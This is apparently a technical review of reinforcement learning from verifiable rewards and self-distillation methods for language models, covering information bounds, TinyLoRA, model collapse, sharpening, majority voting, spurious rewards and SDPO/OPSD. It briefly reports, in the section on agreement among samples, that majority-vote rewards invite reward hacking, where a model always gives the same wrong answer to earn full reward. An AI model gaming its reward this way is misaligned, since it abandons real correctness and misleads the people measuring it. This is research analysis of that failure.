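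By Ord's figures, R1-Zero's 5.3 million verdicts supplied no more information than about 1.8 million tokens of ordinary text, or roughly a dozen novels. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose about fivefold, a gain that training on a dozen more novels would be very unlikely to produce.

Ord acknowledges that the figures are upper limits and that a model may fall far short of them in either kind of training. He also acknowledges that some information is much more valuable than other information, since it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. Trainers could also give partial credit, but Ord doubts that a model would get more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

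Written feedback could supply much more information. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written comments could carry about 17,600. The second figure holds only if every possible string of tokens is equally likely, so real comments carry far less. If the only goal is a correct answer, one bit is enough to report whether the model achieved it.

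Ord expects the shortage of information to limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. Reinforcement learning would still produce large gains on the tasks developers train for, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining. Ord cites DeepMind's early game-playing agents as examples. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another, and an agent with superhuman skill at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

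Those agents had no broad pretraining, so they may be a poor guide to language models. Li and colleagues cite a judge model that was trained only on right-or-wrong labels in mathematics but also became better at judging code, logic and general reasoning. They suggest that such a simple signal transfers well because it contains nothing specific to mathematics. This is only modest evidence against the prediction, however, because judging answers is a narrower skill than those Ord has in mind.

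### Few bits, all about the task

Ord's ratio compares amounts of information, regardless of what the information is about. Pretraining on a web page teaches a model a lot about the page's wording and only incidentally how to solve a problem. The answer check's verdict is only about whether the model succeeded. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve performance on a task efficiently even if it supplies very few bits.

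Li and colleagues prove that the information in any feedback signal splits into information about whether a response is acceptable and information about which response it is among those of equal merit. A right-or-wrong verdict contains none of the second kind. If a problem has 1,024 equally good solutions, a model that learns to reproduce one reference solution needs 10 bits to identify it among the others, and those bits don't make its answers any more correct.

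Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small an update can be and still improve reasoning. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the weights only along fixed directions derived from the original weights and random matrices. Training adjusts a short list of numbers that set how far the weights move along each direction, and all layers can share the list.

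When a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, reinforcement learning reached 91% accuracy with 13 trainable numbers, and supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. With 120 trainable numbers, the scores were 95% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trainable numbers.

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is far too little to store solutions to the 7,500 training problems. The run used about 90,000 attempts, which could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, so the trained model kept at most a few bits out of every thousand.

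The size of the model's improvement on GSM8K is less clear. Morris and colleagues write that the untrained model scored 76%, but their results table lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for a smaller one. If 88.2% is right, 91% is a small gain, and supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's accuracy. Their results with a harder training set are more convincing. Training only 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%.

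Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only needed to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions. The method worked less well on Llama models, which barely improved with fewer than five trainable numbers. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also concludes that reinforcement learning mostly selects among abilities the model already has. It reports training small adapters on just 100 problems to imitate models that had been through reinforcement learning. The adapters matched those models' accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500.

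### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct traces

The 91% and 83% results come from training that differed in both the objective and the source of the text. The model trained on its own attempts in reinforcement learning, but on solutions it hadn't written in supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own outputs might give different results. Their theoretical argument treats the supervised examples as correct samples from the model, so the experiment doesn't quite test the case they analyse.

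Filtered self-training uses the same token-by-token loss as supervised fine-tuning, but the model wrote the tokens itself, so training on its unfiltered samples has no effect on average. The expected signal comes entirely from the filter, which supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits per accepted trace, where $p$ is the probability that a trace is accepted, whether the trace has 100 tokens or 10,000. If supervised fine-tuning does worse than reinforcement learning because learning to predict every token obscures the useful signal, then filtered self-training should avoid that problem and come close to reinforcement learning.

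Experiments by Xiong and colleagues support the second prediction. On the Qwen model, plain filtered self-training scored about the same as PPO (52.3% against 52.5%), and RAFT++, which adds clipping, nearly matched GRPO. Xiong and colleagues attribute GRPO's late lead to a loss of variety in RAFT++'s outputs, which is a different problem from noisy tokens.

Chaudhry's larger gap came from filtered fine-tuning that took all its samples from the starting model. As the model trains on these fixed traces, they become less typical of what it would currently write. It may then start to learn their accidental features, much as it would from someone else's solutions. The contrast between the answer check's targeted verdicts and the noisy tokens of a trace therefore applies to text from other sources, and perhaps to old samples, but largely disappears when the model trains on its own fresh, correct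 traces.

Token-by-token feedback can work better than verdicts alone. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a teacher with reinforcement learning and no tight limit on its size. They then trained a TinyLoRA student to match the teacher's token probabilities on text the student wrote. For the same number of steps, this student earned about 10% more reward on mathematics problems than one trained directly with reinforcement learning. The teacher's probabilities reflected the verdicts from its own training, so the feedback on each token was relevant to the task.

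The small size of the update also let Zhu, Alur and Kang prove that the student's gains carry over to new problems. An update of a few kilobytes can't store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so a high score on them must come largely from something more general. In four domains, the student's guaranteed minimum accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as those in training, so it is compatible with Ord's prediction of narrow gains.

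### What the bits are about

The information in a verdict is targeted in the sense that it shows which of the model's existing behaviours succeed. Let $B$ be the strategy the model uses in an attempt. The verdict's information about that choice is

$$I(B;V) = H(\bar{s}) - \sum_i w_i H(s_i)$$

where the model uses strategy $i$ with probability $w_i$ and succeeds with it at rate $s_i$, and $\bar{s}$ is its overall accuracy. If it uses two strategies equally often, with success rates of 90% and 20%, the verdict carries 0.99 bits. Of these, 0.40 concern which strategy works better. The other 0.60 (the figures are rounded) reflect whether the chosen strategy happened to work this time.

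The answer check provides no information about features of a trace that are unrelated to success, such as whether it says "together" or "in total". In a finite batch, one wording will still appear in more correct traces than the other by chance, but over many fresh samples these differences cancel out, while the advantage of a better strategy accumulates.

As the model adopts the better strategy, there is less left to learn about the choice, so the 0.40 bits fall to 0.26 after one exact round of filtering and to 0.02 after three. If both strategies work equally well, the verdicts contain no information about which to prefer, even at a success rate of 50%, where each verdict carries a full bit.

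A few well-chosen bits can therefore have a large effect on a pretrained model. Teaching a model arithmetic, English and how museum tickets work takes an enormous amount of information, but one bit is enough to record which of two strategies to use. The 208 bits in the 13-number Qwen update could record 208 such choices. However, checking the model's own attempts provides no direct evidence about a strategy it never tries.

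## Training on one's own outputs without an answer check

Several training methods improve a model without an answer check. The data processing inequality allows this because it limits how much information the model has about the answers, but not how well the model uses it. The simplest form of pure self-distillation trains on every sample. Other methods change the sampling settings, keep the samples that the model scores highest, or keep those whose final answers agree.

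### Plain copies and model collapse

If a developer samples from a model at temperature 1 and fine-tunes it on everything it writes, the expected update is zero, so the model changes only because of sampling noise. A single round usually does little harm, but the noise accumulates over many rounds and can cause model collapse.

Suppose the model answers the ticket problem with trace A 30% of the time and trace B 70% of the time, and each round trains it to match the proportions in ten new samples exactly. On average, A's share stays at 30%. But a batch of ten contains no copy of A with probability $0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$, and a model that fits such a batch never writes A again. If the rounds continue, the model eventually writes only one of the two traces, with a 70% chance that it is B. With $n$ samples per round, the expected value of $p(1-p)$, a measure of the remaining variety, shrinks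 by a fraction $1/n$ each round. It halves in about seven rounds with 10 samples and in about 700 rounds with 1,000.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study the same process in linear regression, which estimates a set of coefficients from noisy measurements. Each fitted model generates new measurements, and the next model is fitted to those alone. On average the estimate does not change, but each round adds an expected squared error proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of measurements generated in that round. The total added error grows without limit if $n$ stays the same, but if $n$ doubles every round, the total never exceeds twice the error added in the first round.

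Unfiltered retraining therefore doesn't always cause collapse. In Yi and colleagues' experiments, an image generator that started from only 500 handwritten digits degraded severely over 40 rounds, but a small language model retrained on its own news summaries for 15 rounds fluctuated around its original score. The language model used greedy decoding, which adds no sampling noise.

### Changed temperature and truncation

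The strongest evidence that a model can improve by training on its own unchecked outputs comes from an Apple paper, *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They removed only empty responses and single-line stubs, ran no tests, and fine-tuned each model on its own solutions. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench v6.

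| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@5 before | Pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

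The method, simple self-distillation, is more than copying because it changes the sampling settings. It uses a different temperature, and it truncates the distribution, which means that it discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k truncation keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. If the original model gives token $v$ a probability of $p_0(v)$, and $S$ is the set of tokens that survive, the model trains towards

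$$q(v) = \frac{p_0(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{u \in S} p_0(u)^{1/T}} \quad \text{for } v \in S$$

and towards zero for every other token. This target differs from the model's own distribution, so the expected update is no longer zero.

Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program, locks and forks. At a lock, only one token is right, but a little probability is spread over many wrong ones. At a fork, several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions. Lowering the temperature makes errors at locks less likely but also reduces variety at forks, so any single temperature is a compromise.

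The table applies the formula to two positions in the ticket problem, with a temperature of 1.5, top-k of 10 and top-p of 0.95.

| Position | Original probabilities | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Lock: after "24 + 18 =" | "42" 97%, 300 other tokens 0.01% each | "42" 100% |
| Fork: first word of the solution | Three sensible openings 60%, 30% and 5%, 500 other tokens 0.01% each | 55%, 35% and 10% |

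The same settings remove all the uncertainty at the lock and spread probability more evenly at the fork. Small gains at locks compound. In a program with 100 locks, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time gets them all right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per lock, this rises to 90%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better sampling settings alone would have helped the original model. Qwen3 30B Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures they tried, and the trained model scored 11.8 points above the best of these. They conclude that no decoding settings can reproduce the effect, which holds for the standard settings they tested, where the temperature is applied first and truncation second. A model that fitted its training target exactly would behave just like the original model sampled with the settings used to generate the training data. The extra benefit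 would come from applying a temperature and truncation again, to a distribution that has already lost its unlikely tokens. In principle, a custom sampler could apply both rounds to the original model.

In another test, they sampled at a temperature of 2 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on them still raised pass@1 to 48.1%, provided that truncation was used when sampling from the trained model, so correct programs in the training data can't explain much of the gain.

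Simple self-distillation doesn't evaluate individual solutions, but Zhang and colleagues searched over temperatures using LiveCodeBench v6 scores, which may have added a little outside information about correctness. The 30B Instruct model also improved on the earlier problems in LiveCodeBench v5, from 45.8% to 54.3%. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models with the original ones, so these results don't measure how much more a filter based on unit tests would have added.

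By contrast, the unfiltered programs that made Lee and Liang's model worse at coding came from a different version of Qwen3 4B, sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. A temperature below 1 makes the target sharper at forks as well as locks, which might explain the different result, but the problems and training settings also differed. Unfiltered self-training can evidently help or hurt, and nobody has yet isolated the details that determine which happens.

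### Sharpening towards the model's preferred responses

Another approach is to let the model rate its own samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. They define a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}$, a score computed entirely from the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and train a new model to produce the response with the highest score:

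$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_y\, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x; \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The score could be the model's own rating of a response, or its confidence in the answer. The theory mostly uses the simplest choice, the log-probability of the whole response, $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$.

A model may not write its most likely response, even with greedy decoding. Suppose it starts the ticket problem by counting all the visitors with probability 0.6 and by pricing the adults with probability 0.4. The first opening leads to two wrong solutions equally often, so each has a probability of 0.3. The second leads to trace A nine times out of ten, so trace A has a probability of 0.36. Trace A is the most likely response, but greedy decoding misses it by choosing the more likely opening.

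Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. Sharpening exploits this difference by drawing $N$ samples, keeping the most likely one and fine-tuning on it. This adds no information, because the original model already determines which response is most likely, but it reduces the computation needed to generate a likely response.

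The search succeeds only if the preferred response turns up among the samples. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most likely response to prompt $x$. In the ticket example it is $1/0.36 \approx 2.8$. If the most likely response had a probability of only 1 in 10,000, the coefficient would be 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples this method needs grows in proportion to $C_{\text{cov}}$, and that in the worst case no method that only samples and scores responses can avoid this. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can do better if the model class has a suitable structure. The condition is strict for long traces, since any exact sequence of 500 tokens is usually very improbable, so they also prove a version that accepts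 responses close to the most likely one.

This coverage concerns the model's most likely response, which may be wrong. If trace B were the most likely response, sharpening would make the model write trace B every time. The method therefore works only where likelier responses are more often correct.

In every combination of model and task that Huang and colleagues tested, the model tended to assign higher likelihoods to correct responses than to incorrect ones. Choosing the most likely of up to 50 samples always beat ordinary sampling, and often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5 Mini on the chosen responses to MATH problems raised its accuracy by 19%, relative to greedy decoding by the original model. The gain on GSM8K was only 2%, and the researchers had picked combinations that already looked promising. Selection by likelihood also failed in some cases, because it favoured short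 responses that skipped useful reasoning or because the model was too weak to evaluate responses.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) report a clearer failure in *Beyond Model Collapse*, where a model often generated a good answer but did not give it the highest probability. They trained the model to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices and used a search that kept the 50 most promising candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate that the model rated most likely was that close for only 19.2%, slightly fewer than with greedy decoding.

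### The generation-verification gap

Whether self-selection helps depends on how much better the selected responses are than the rest. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define this difference as the generation-verification gap. Let $f$ be the model that writes the responses, $g$ the model that scores them, and $J$ the average quality of a distribution of responses, which is accuracy when each is simply right or wrong. Then

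$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $\hat{u}_g$ is the score, $w$ converts it into a weight, and $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the original distribution after reweighting. A simple filter gives accepted responses a weight of 1 and rejected ones a weight of 0. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

For example, suppose 40 of 100 attempts at a problem are correct, and the model accepts 30 of the correct ones and 20 of the incorrect ones. Accuracy is 60% among the accepted attempts and 40% among all attempts, so the gap is 20 points. A perfect answer check would accept only the 40 correct attempts, for a gap of 60 points. The relative gap is the model's gap divided by this maximum, which here is one third.

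Song and colleagues measured the gap before any fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can raise a score for reasons other than the filter. Some of their models gained more than the filter could explain, because they learned to put the answer in the required format.

On mathematics problems, almost no method of self-verification produced a positive gap for the smallest models, even though they solved some of the problems. With the more reliable verification methods, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute. The gap was close to zero on factual questions, where a model that doesn't know the answer generally can't recognize it either. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model answered 41% of these questions correctly, and filtering its own answers added less than half a percentage point.

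Results differed on small Sudoku puzzles, where only the largest models benefited from checking their own solutions, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter model from about 9% to 26%. Even an easy check requires some skill, since models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing from it.

Song and colleagues also found that the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds when models trained repeatedly on solutions they had accepted themselves. This held for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rejected rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

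### Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang's method, Self-Verified Distillation, tries to widen the gap by making the model check its work several times. It starts with questions that have no stored answers. The model writes eight solutions to each question and puts each one through three checks:

1. It reconstructs the question from the solution and compares it with the real one.
2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
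3. It judges whether the answer is correct.

The model repeats each check five times, and a solution enters the training set only if it passes every time. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B on the 2026 AIME and on a 2025 contest from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT).

| Method | Model calls per test problem | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 59.3% | 39.3% |
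| Training after a simple correctness check | 1 | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Training after all three checks | 1 | 69.3% | 46.0% |
| All three checks at test time, no training | Up to 168 | 68.0% | 45.3% |

The average gain from full self-verification is 8.4 points. The trained model does about as well with one call as the original does with up to 168 calls. This fits Huang and colleagues' account that training stores the results of extra computation.

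When the model wrote few solutions per question, requiring more favourable verdicts could leave too little to train on. The gains were also less consistent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, fell from 12.3% to 11.4%. Repeated verdicts from one model also tend to share the same mistakes. For example, if the model consistently treats the museum's discount as applying to everyone, collecting five verdicts won't remove trace B.

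### Agreement among samples

In majority voting, a model solves a problem many times, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct. Huang and colleagues treat this as a form of sharpening in which the self-reward is the total probability of all responses that share an answer. At test time, majority voting generally improved accuracy more than selecting responses by their individual likelihood did. Different valid traces can reach the same answer, and voting counts them together.

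Reinforcement learning can also use the majority vote in place of an answer key, rewarding every attempt that matches the majority. This amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. If a problem has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a vote among 15 attempts is right about 79% of the time. At 40%, the vote's accuracy falls to about 21%.

Now take 60 problems of the first kind and 40 of the second. The model starts at 52% accuracy. If training on the majority answer uses large groups and continues until it converges, the model always solves the first 60 problems and never solves the other 40, which it used to solve on some attempts. Accuracy rises to 60%. With an answer key, the model could have learned to solve all 100.

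Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting and related internal rewards as promising at first but prone to reward hacking and collapse in longer runs. A model can earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer every time.

### Random and incorrect rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao and colleagues, challenged the need for an answer check by training models with rewards unrelated to correctness. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

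One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. From this partial text, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of all the problems correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen reproduced none of the missing text.

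Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that couldn't have been in the pretraining data. Training on correct rewards steadily improved Qwen. Random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve the model, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged it. They also found that a standard chat format lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500, so part of the apparent improvement came from recovering from an unsuitable prompt.

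If the model had memorized the answers, it is unclear why it needed training to produce them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards would cancel out on average without clipping. Clipping typically limits the relative change in a token's probability to 20%, so a token at 5% can rise only to 6%, while a token at 90% has a limit of 108%, which it can never reach. The limit therefore holds back rare tokens more, which favours what the model already does. For Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning in the style of computer code, which happened to work well.

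Later studies complicate both explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the outputs are. It also argues that its training data was uncontaminated, but the model could still have memorized test problems before that training. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded the format and length of responses, and found gains on benchmarks from 2025 and gains without clipping. Those rewards aren't random, however, since someone has to decide what format and length a good solution should have.

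*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. This pattern suggests that the prompt can elicit useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

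These studies differ in their models, prompts and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. All the explanations attribute the gains to something already in the model or the prompt. The results are therefore more a reason for caution about benchmarks than an argument for using random rewards. Random rewards also lowered accuracy by almost 20 points in Chaudhry's counting task.

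### Traces with wrong answers

Fine-tuning on traces that reach wrong answers also provides evidence against strict filtering. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that such traces could be better training data than solutions written by people. A stronger model, usually from the same family, wrote the traces, so this was distillation from a teacher rather than pure self-distillation.

A trace with a wrong answer can still contain many good steps. Trace B, for example, adds the visitors and multiplies correctly before misapplying the discount. Text from a related model may also be easier to learn from than human text, as Singh and colleagues suggested for a model's own solutions. The experiment supports keeping some partly correct reasoning, but a comparison with human data doesn't show that correctness is unimportant.

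*Hint Tuning* (2026) compares training on filtered and unfiltered traces. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on the 2025 AIME and 53.3% on a 2025 HMMT contest, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3% and 33.3%. The filter removed more than half of the data, especially the long traces on difficult problems, so the scores may have dropped because the training set was smaller and less varied. A random selection of 421 traces would have been a fairer comparison. The AIME difference is also only two problems out of 30. Still, a filter can do harm if it leaves a small training set of mostly easy problems.

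### What verification changes in theory

Mathematical models of retraining help to separate the effect of a filter from these complications. Feng and colleagues consider a task with two possible labels, where a model labels the data and a verifier decides which examples to keep. Let $p$ be the share of labels that are wrong, $\phi$ the probability of keeping a correct label and $\psi$ the probability of keeping a wrong one. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate if

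$$p < \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above this threshold. The condition is equivalent to $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means that most of the kept labels are correct. A verifier that keeps 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones can cope with a model that is wrong up to 80% of the time. Without a filter, the threshold is 50%. The sharp switch depends on having two labels and infinite data, so the exact threshold doesn't carry over to mathematics problems with many possible wrong answers.

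In Yi and colleagues' regression model, the verifier uses approximate values for the true coefficients and rejects generated data that doesn't fit them. Each round of filtered retraining moves the model's estimate towards the verifier's values, whereas unfiltered retraining only adds noise. With enough data in later rounds, the estimate converges to those values, which are the true coefficients if the verifier is right. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model may improve at first, because filtering reduces noise, and then level off or get worse as it takes on the bias.

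Their image generator followed the first part of this pattern. Each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's images. The generator started from 500 images, and after 40 rounds it scored 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. The extra information came from the verifier's training data.

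In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) study a verifier that knows the truth and accepts any answer within $\delta$ of it. They find that some randomness in the generated answers helps. Suppose a model predicts 45 where the truth is 42, and the verifier accepts answers between 41 and 43. Without randomness, every answer is 45 and the verifier rejects them all. If the answers vary around 45 with a standard deviation of 10, the verifier accepts about 8% of them, and the accepted answers average about 42.01. Training on the accepted answers removes almost all of the error.

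When $\delta$ is small compared with the randomness, repeated rounds shrink the original error geometrically, provided that training updates all the coefficients. But a narrower range also leaves fewer accepted samples. If training updates only some of the coefficients, errors in the frozen ones make this shortage more harmful, and narrowing the range beyond a certain point makes predictions worse.

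## Self-distillation in which the teacher copy sees the answer

Privileged-information self-distillation also trains a model to match its own probabilities, but it brings in outside information through a prompt. It uses two copies of the model, a student that gets only the problem and a teacher that also gets material such as a correct solution or the error message from a failed program. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method relies on the teacher using this material to identify where the student's attempt went wrong.

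### From one verdict to a signal for every token

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes a trace for the problem.
2. A program builds the teacher's prompt from the problem, the extra material and an instruction to solve the problem.
3. The teacher processes the student's trace and gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. It writes no text of its own.
4. Training adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, which stay fixed during the update.

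STaR's rationalization also shows the model the answer, but it trains on a new trace that the model writes with the hint. Here the student learns from its own trace. If $c$ is the extra material and $\pi_T$ the teacher, a common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

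Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show that the gradient of this loss has the form of a policy gradient. The advantage of each possible token $v$ is the logarithm of how much the extra material changes its probability:

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_T(v \mid x, c, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the student answers the ticket problem with trace B, which halves the adults' fares, and the teacher's prompt contains trace A. Suppose also that half of the attempts in the GRPO group are correct. The probabilities in the table are invented.

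| Position in trace B | Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage from teacher | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "5 × 12 =" | "60" | 98% | 98% | 0 | −1 |
| After "Children pay half, so" | "60" | 70% | 10% | −1.95 | −1 |
| After "60 ÷ 2 =" | "30" | 97% | 97% | 0 | −1 |
| After "Answer:" | "30" | 95% | 19% | −1.61 | −1 |

GRPO penalizes the correct multiplication as much as the mistake. The teacher's probabilities don't penalize the arithmetic, but they do penalize the step that halves the whole total. They can also favour a token the student didn't write. If the student gives "subtract" a probability of 5% at the second position and the teacher gives it 60%, its advantage is +2.48.

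### The case for SDPO and OPSD

Hübotter and colleagues call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). On programming tasks, the teacher's prompt contains the error output, along with a correct program if another attempt at the same problem succeeded. On tasks where the only feedback is right or wrong, the teacher's prompt for a failed attempt contains a successful attempt at the same problem, so SDPO needs no human-written solutions.

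On LiveCodeBench v6, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's responses were less than a third as long. To find out where the gains came from, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each trace, so that every token in it got the same value. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than SDPO with separate values for each token, which suggests that the extra material shown to the teacher and the token-level credit both helped.

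The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback in its prompt. SDPO's lead over GRPO was larger for larger Qwen3 models, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. With capable models, error messages can help even before any attempt has succeeded, when GRPO has no signal. In one experiment, a model trained on one hard programming question at a time, using questions that 64 ordinary attempts would solve less than 3% of the time. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding a solution.

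*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), which shows the teacher a reference solution from the training set. OPSD uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from teacher to student. The experiments used Qwen3 models, which have a thinking mode that produces a long reasoning trace before the answer. Zhao and colleagues turned this mode on for the teacher and off for the student. The table shows average scores on three mathematics competitions, with thinking mode on during testing.

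| Model | Untrained | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, best checkpoint | OPSD, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.1% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |

OPSD sampled one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO sampled eight of up to 16,000. For the two larger models, this reduction in sampling is more impressive than the gain in accuracy, especially since the best checkpoints were chosen by test score. Zhao and colleagues also had to cap each token's contribution to the loss, because differences on stylistic words otherwise outweighed differences on mathematics.

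### When matching the teacher raises accuracy

Training towards a better-informed teacher doesn't automatically improve the student. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, state the assumption that would justify it. The teacher has to approximate $\pi^*$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ when the reference is the current policy. In that case $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi^*)$ equals $\log Z - r/\beta$, where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and

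$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\log Z - \frac{r}{\beta}\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x)$$

The $\log Z$ term drops out of the expected gradient, as a baseline does, so reducing the divergence moves the weights in the same direction as the policy gradient.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the assumption on a tool-use task. The model solved 42% of examples unaided and 100% with a demonstration in its prompt, and all 50 traces they inspected contained valid reasoning. The model with the demonstration also stayed fairly close to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations. These results are encouraging, but they measure the traces the teacher writes, while the method uses the teacher to score traces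 the student has written. The ideal policy also raises the probability of all correct traces by the same factor, whereas a teacher with one trace in its prompt may raise the probability of that trace and lower the probability of other valid solutions.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that a step towards a better teacher can lower the student's reward. Their proof covers an idealized update on whole responses, which the ticket problem can illustrate:

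| Response | Student | Teacher with trace A in its prompt | Student after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A (correct) | 5% | 90% | 8% |
| Children as 1.5 adults (correct) | 45% | 1% | 39% |
| Trace B (wrong) | 50% | 9% | 53% |

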